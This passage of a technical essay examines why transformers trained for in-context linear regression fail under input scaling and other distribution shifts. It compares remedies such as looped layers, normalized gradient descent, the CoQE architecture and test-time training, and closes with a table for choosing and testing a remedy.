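This formula is zero at both training variances for any even $k$. After $k$ gradient steps with the step size that training selects, the estimate is still missing a share $((a-\gamma)/a)^k$ of the weights. The two training variances are equally far from $a$, so this share is $(b/a)^k$ at both. The trained model scales up its estimate to compensate, and this correction is exact at the two training variances but wrong at almost every other variance. The table shows the result of training at scales 1 and 2 (variances 1 and 4).

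| Input scale at test | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 49% | 37% | 18% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 2.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 times the signal | 2,700 times | 4.5 million times |

More iterations during training almost remove the error at scale 1.5, because both the missing share and the correction for it shrink. The remaining computation is close to plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

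However, the theorem guarantees an improvement from plain gradient descent only for variances below $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, which here means scales below 2.24. At scale 3 the steps are too long, and every further iteration increases the error. So the remedy works for scales between or slightly beyond those in training, but it would produce very large errors on much larger inputs.

### Sharing one layer across iterations

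Part of the benefit comes from using the same layer every time. In a linear model with four separate layers, two could have step sizes that fit the two training variances exactly, and the training loss would then not constrain the other two. A looped model repeats one layer, so it has no spare layers for training to leave unconstrained. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) also concludes that looped transformers are more robust to new covariances than ordinary multilayer ones. Its analysis assumes that, in every direction, a minimum share of the training prompts have a variance near the top of the allowed range. This condition is useful in practice because, without such prompts, training does little to discourage steps that are too long for large inputs.

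The guarantees for looped models cover only modest shifts. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), a linear model trained on one covariance $\Sigma^*$ has an error bound that shrinks with more loops if the test prompt's covariance satisfies

$$\zeta\, \Sigma^* \preceq \Sigma^{\text{out}} \preceq (2-\zeta)\,\Sigma^*, \qquad 0 < \zeta < 1 .$$

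In other words, the variance must stay below twice its training value in every direction, so the inputs can't be scaled by more than $\sqrt2$. The condition applies to the examples in the prompt. With 40 standard Gaussian examples in 20 dimensions, the variance in the direction of largest spread is typically about 2.6, so if $\Sigma^{\text{out}}$ is an average over the examples, the guarantee doesn't cover most ordinary prompts of that length.

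Yang and colleagues tested looping in a full GPT-2-type transformer. They trained a single layer to run 20 times, adding the original prompt to its input each time, and compared it with the standard 12-layer model. The looped model has 0.79 million parameters instead of 9.48 million and is about as accurate on ordinary prompts. It did better on skewed inputs, and its error peak under label noise was lower. On tripled inputs it did worse than the standard model. Yang and colleagues attribute all three results to a preference for simpler solutions. (They show them as curves, without giving the errors in the text.)

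The looped model has fewer parameters than the standard model but doesn't save computation, since it needs 20 passes through a layer instead of 12. When trained with only 12 loops, it failed to match the standard model. Running more loops at test time doesn't help much. A model trained with enough loops settles on an answer before the last loop and keeps it, while a model trained with too few can diverge if it keeps running. The number of loops therefore has to be chosen before training, but accuracy on the training distribution may not show whether more would help. In a symbol-lookup task in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, looped transformers reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training distribution with about 2 loops, but their accuracy on a held-out kind of sequence kept improving up to about 44 loops.

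Normalized gradient descent might remove the problem with large inputs, because it divides each gradient by its length and so prevents huge steps. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies classification with a layer that is trained once and can be applied repeatedly at test time. The layer's outputs closely follow normalized gradient descent. In tests on several shifted distributions, with 20 or 30 dimensions and 500 examples per prompt, the estimate got steadily closer to the true classifier as the layer was applied more times, and it always beat ordinary gradient descent.

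This is encouraging, but classification is an easier problem, because multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class it predicts, while in regression it changes every prediction. The prompts also had about 17 to 25 examples per dimension, compared with two in the standard regression test. I'd want to see the same idea work on tripled regression inputs before calling it a solution.

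### Encoding the examples and the query separately

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, propose an architecture called CoQE. A small network $\phi$ encodes every input on its own, and a transformer turns the encoded examples into a vector $\omega$ that represents the task. The prediction is the inner product

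$$\hat y = \omega(\text{examples})^\top \phi(x_{\text{query}}).$$

An ordinary transformer can mix information about the query and the examples at every layer, but the design here combines them only in this last step. It suits linear functions well, since $\omega$ could serve as the weight vector.

They trained CoQE and a transformer of about the same size on linear functions of 10 variables. CoQE had a lower error on ordinary prompts and on all four kinds of shift:

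- inputs multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2
- weights multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2
- a query with three times the usual standard deviation
- examples in one orthant, with an ordinary query

The first two are very mild. About 16% of ordinary 10-dimensional inputs are longer than the average input at scale 1.2, so 40 inputs at that scale would be unusual together, but any single one would not. The standard model of Garg and colleagues had an error of about 1% of the label variance even at scale 2. The transformer in this comparison was also small, with 3 layers and 0.2 million parameters, and larger transformers often do better on shifted prompts.

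The orthant and query tests are more informative, but CoQE was also better without any shift. The published results are curves, so it's hard to tell whether the shift increased CoQE's error less or CoQE just started with a lower error. Comparing each model's error under shift with its ordinary error would distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues also mention that Mittal and colleagues (2025), who likewise made a model represent the task explicitly, found no improvement under distribution shift.

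CoQE's use of normalization probably limits how far it can extrapolate. The network $\phi$ normalizes its activations before a final linear map, so its output is bounded however large the query is. For a given set of examples, the prediction is therefore bounded too, whereas a linear function is not. Removing that normalization and making $\phi$ linear would fix this for linear regression, but the user would again be supplying the right structure. The architecture also requires prompts that divide cleanly into examples and a query, with a single value as the answer.

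### Updating the weights on the prompt's examples

A model that can't learn an unfamiliar task from its prompt can be trained on it briefly. This method, called test-time training, goes beyond in-context learning as defined here because it changes the model's weights. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simplest version, which uses $n$ labelled examples as a fixed context and another $k$ as queries with known answers. One gradient step on the $k$ prediction errors updates the model, which then predicts new labels for the same task.

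For a single layer of linear attention with standard Gaussian inputs and no noise, the error before the update is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the signal. With the best step size, the update lowers it by about

$$\frac{k}{k+d}\cdot\frac{d^3}{(n+d)^3}$$

of the signal. With $d = 20$, $n = 20$ and $k = 40$, the error falls from 0.51 to about 0.43. This is a modest gain for 40 extra labelled examples. If all 60 went into the prompt of a layer trained for that length, the first formula gives an error of 0.26 with no update at all.

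The update is more useful when a model has to make many predictions for one task. The paper also tests TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by reading the labelled rows in its prompt. After test-time training, TabPFN needed only a third to a fifth as many examples to reach the same performance. The computation in softmax attention grows with the square of the prompt length, so a prompt a fifth as long needs about a twenty-fifth as much.

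The theory covers new weight vectors but not new input distributions, so it doesn't show that an update would fix the failure on tripled inputs. Even a successful update would be specific to one task. In the linear layer, the gradient step adds a rank-one matrix, which mainly changes the response to prompts like the one used for the update. Gozeten and colleagues describe the model as effectively memorizing the target task when the context is short. They also find that, with enough data for the update, starting from zero weights works better than starting from the trained ones.

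### Choosing a remedy and checking it

The right remedy depends on the diagnosed cause of the failure, and it should be tested on a distribution shift that was not used to choose it.

| Diagnosed failure | Remedy to try first | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Error returns to normal when the prompt is rescaled or centred | Rescale or centre every prompt | Skewed inputs of the usual average length |
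| Training left out some input directions | Add inputs from those directions | Directions still missing from training |
| Errors grow at new scales, and prompts can't be corrected beforehand | Train on more scales, including the largest expected, with more iterations | Scales between the training values and above the largest |
| Predictions stop growing with the labels | Shrink the labels and enlarge the prediction | Ordinary labels with a very large query |
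| Model fails on one task that it will meet many times | Update the weights on that task | Another unfamiliar task, without a new update |
| Untrained position vectors cause errors on long prompts | Change the position encoding | Prompts several times longer, with label noise |

A remedy can be useful even if the model still fails other tests. If tripled inputs are the only problem in an application, dividing them by 3 is enough, even though skewed inputs would still cause errors. Those errors matter only if someone takes the repaired model's success as evidence that it has learned a general algorithm.

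It helps to write down the held-out tests before trying any remedy, because it's easy to keep adjusting the training data until every known test passes. If a model fails on tripled inputs and the remedy is to train on scales from 1/2 to 2, scale 3 has to stay out of both the training data and any choice between versions of the model. Skewed inputs and examples in a single orthant can test for other kinds of failure. The comparison should run least squares and the original model on the same prompts, including ordinary ones, where the remedy may have made performance worse.

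If a remedy changes the prompt, running the averaging estimator on the changed prompts shows how much the change does by itself. A remedy that requires new training needs to be tested with several seeds, because a single run could succeed by luck.
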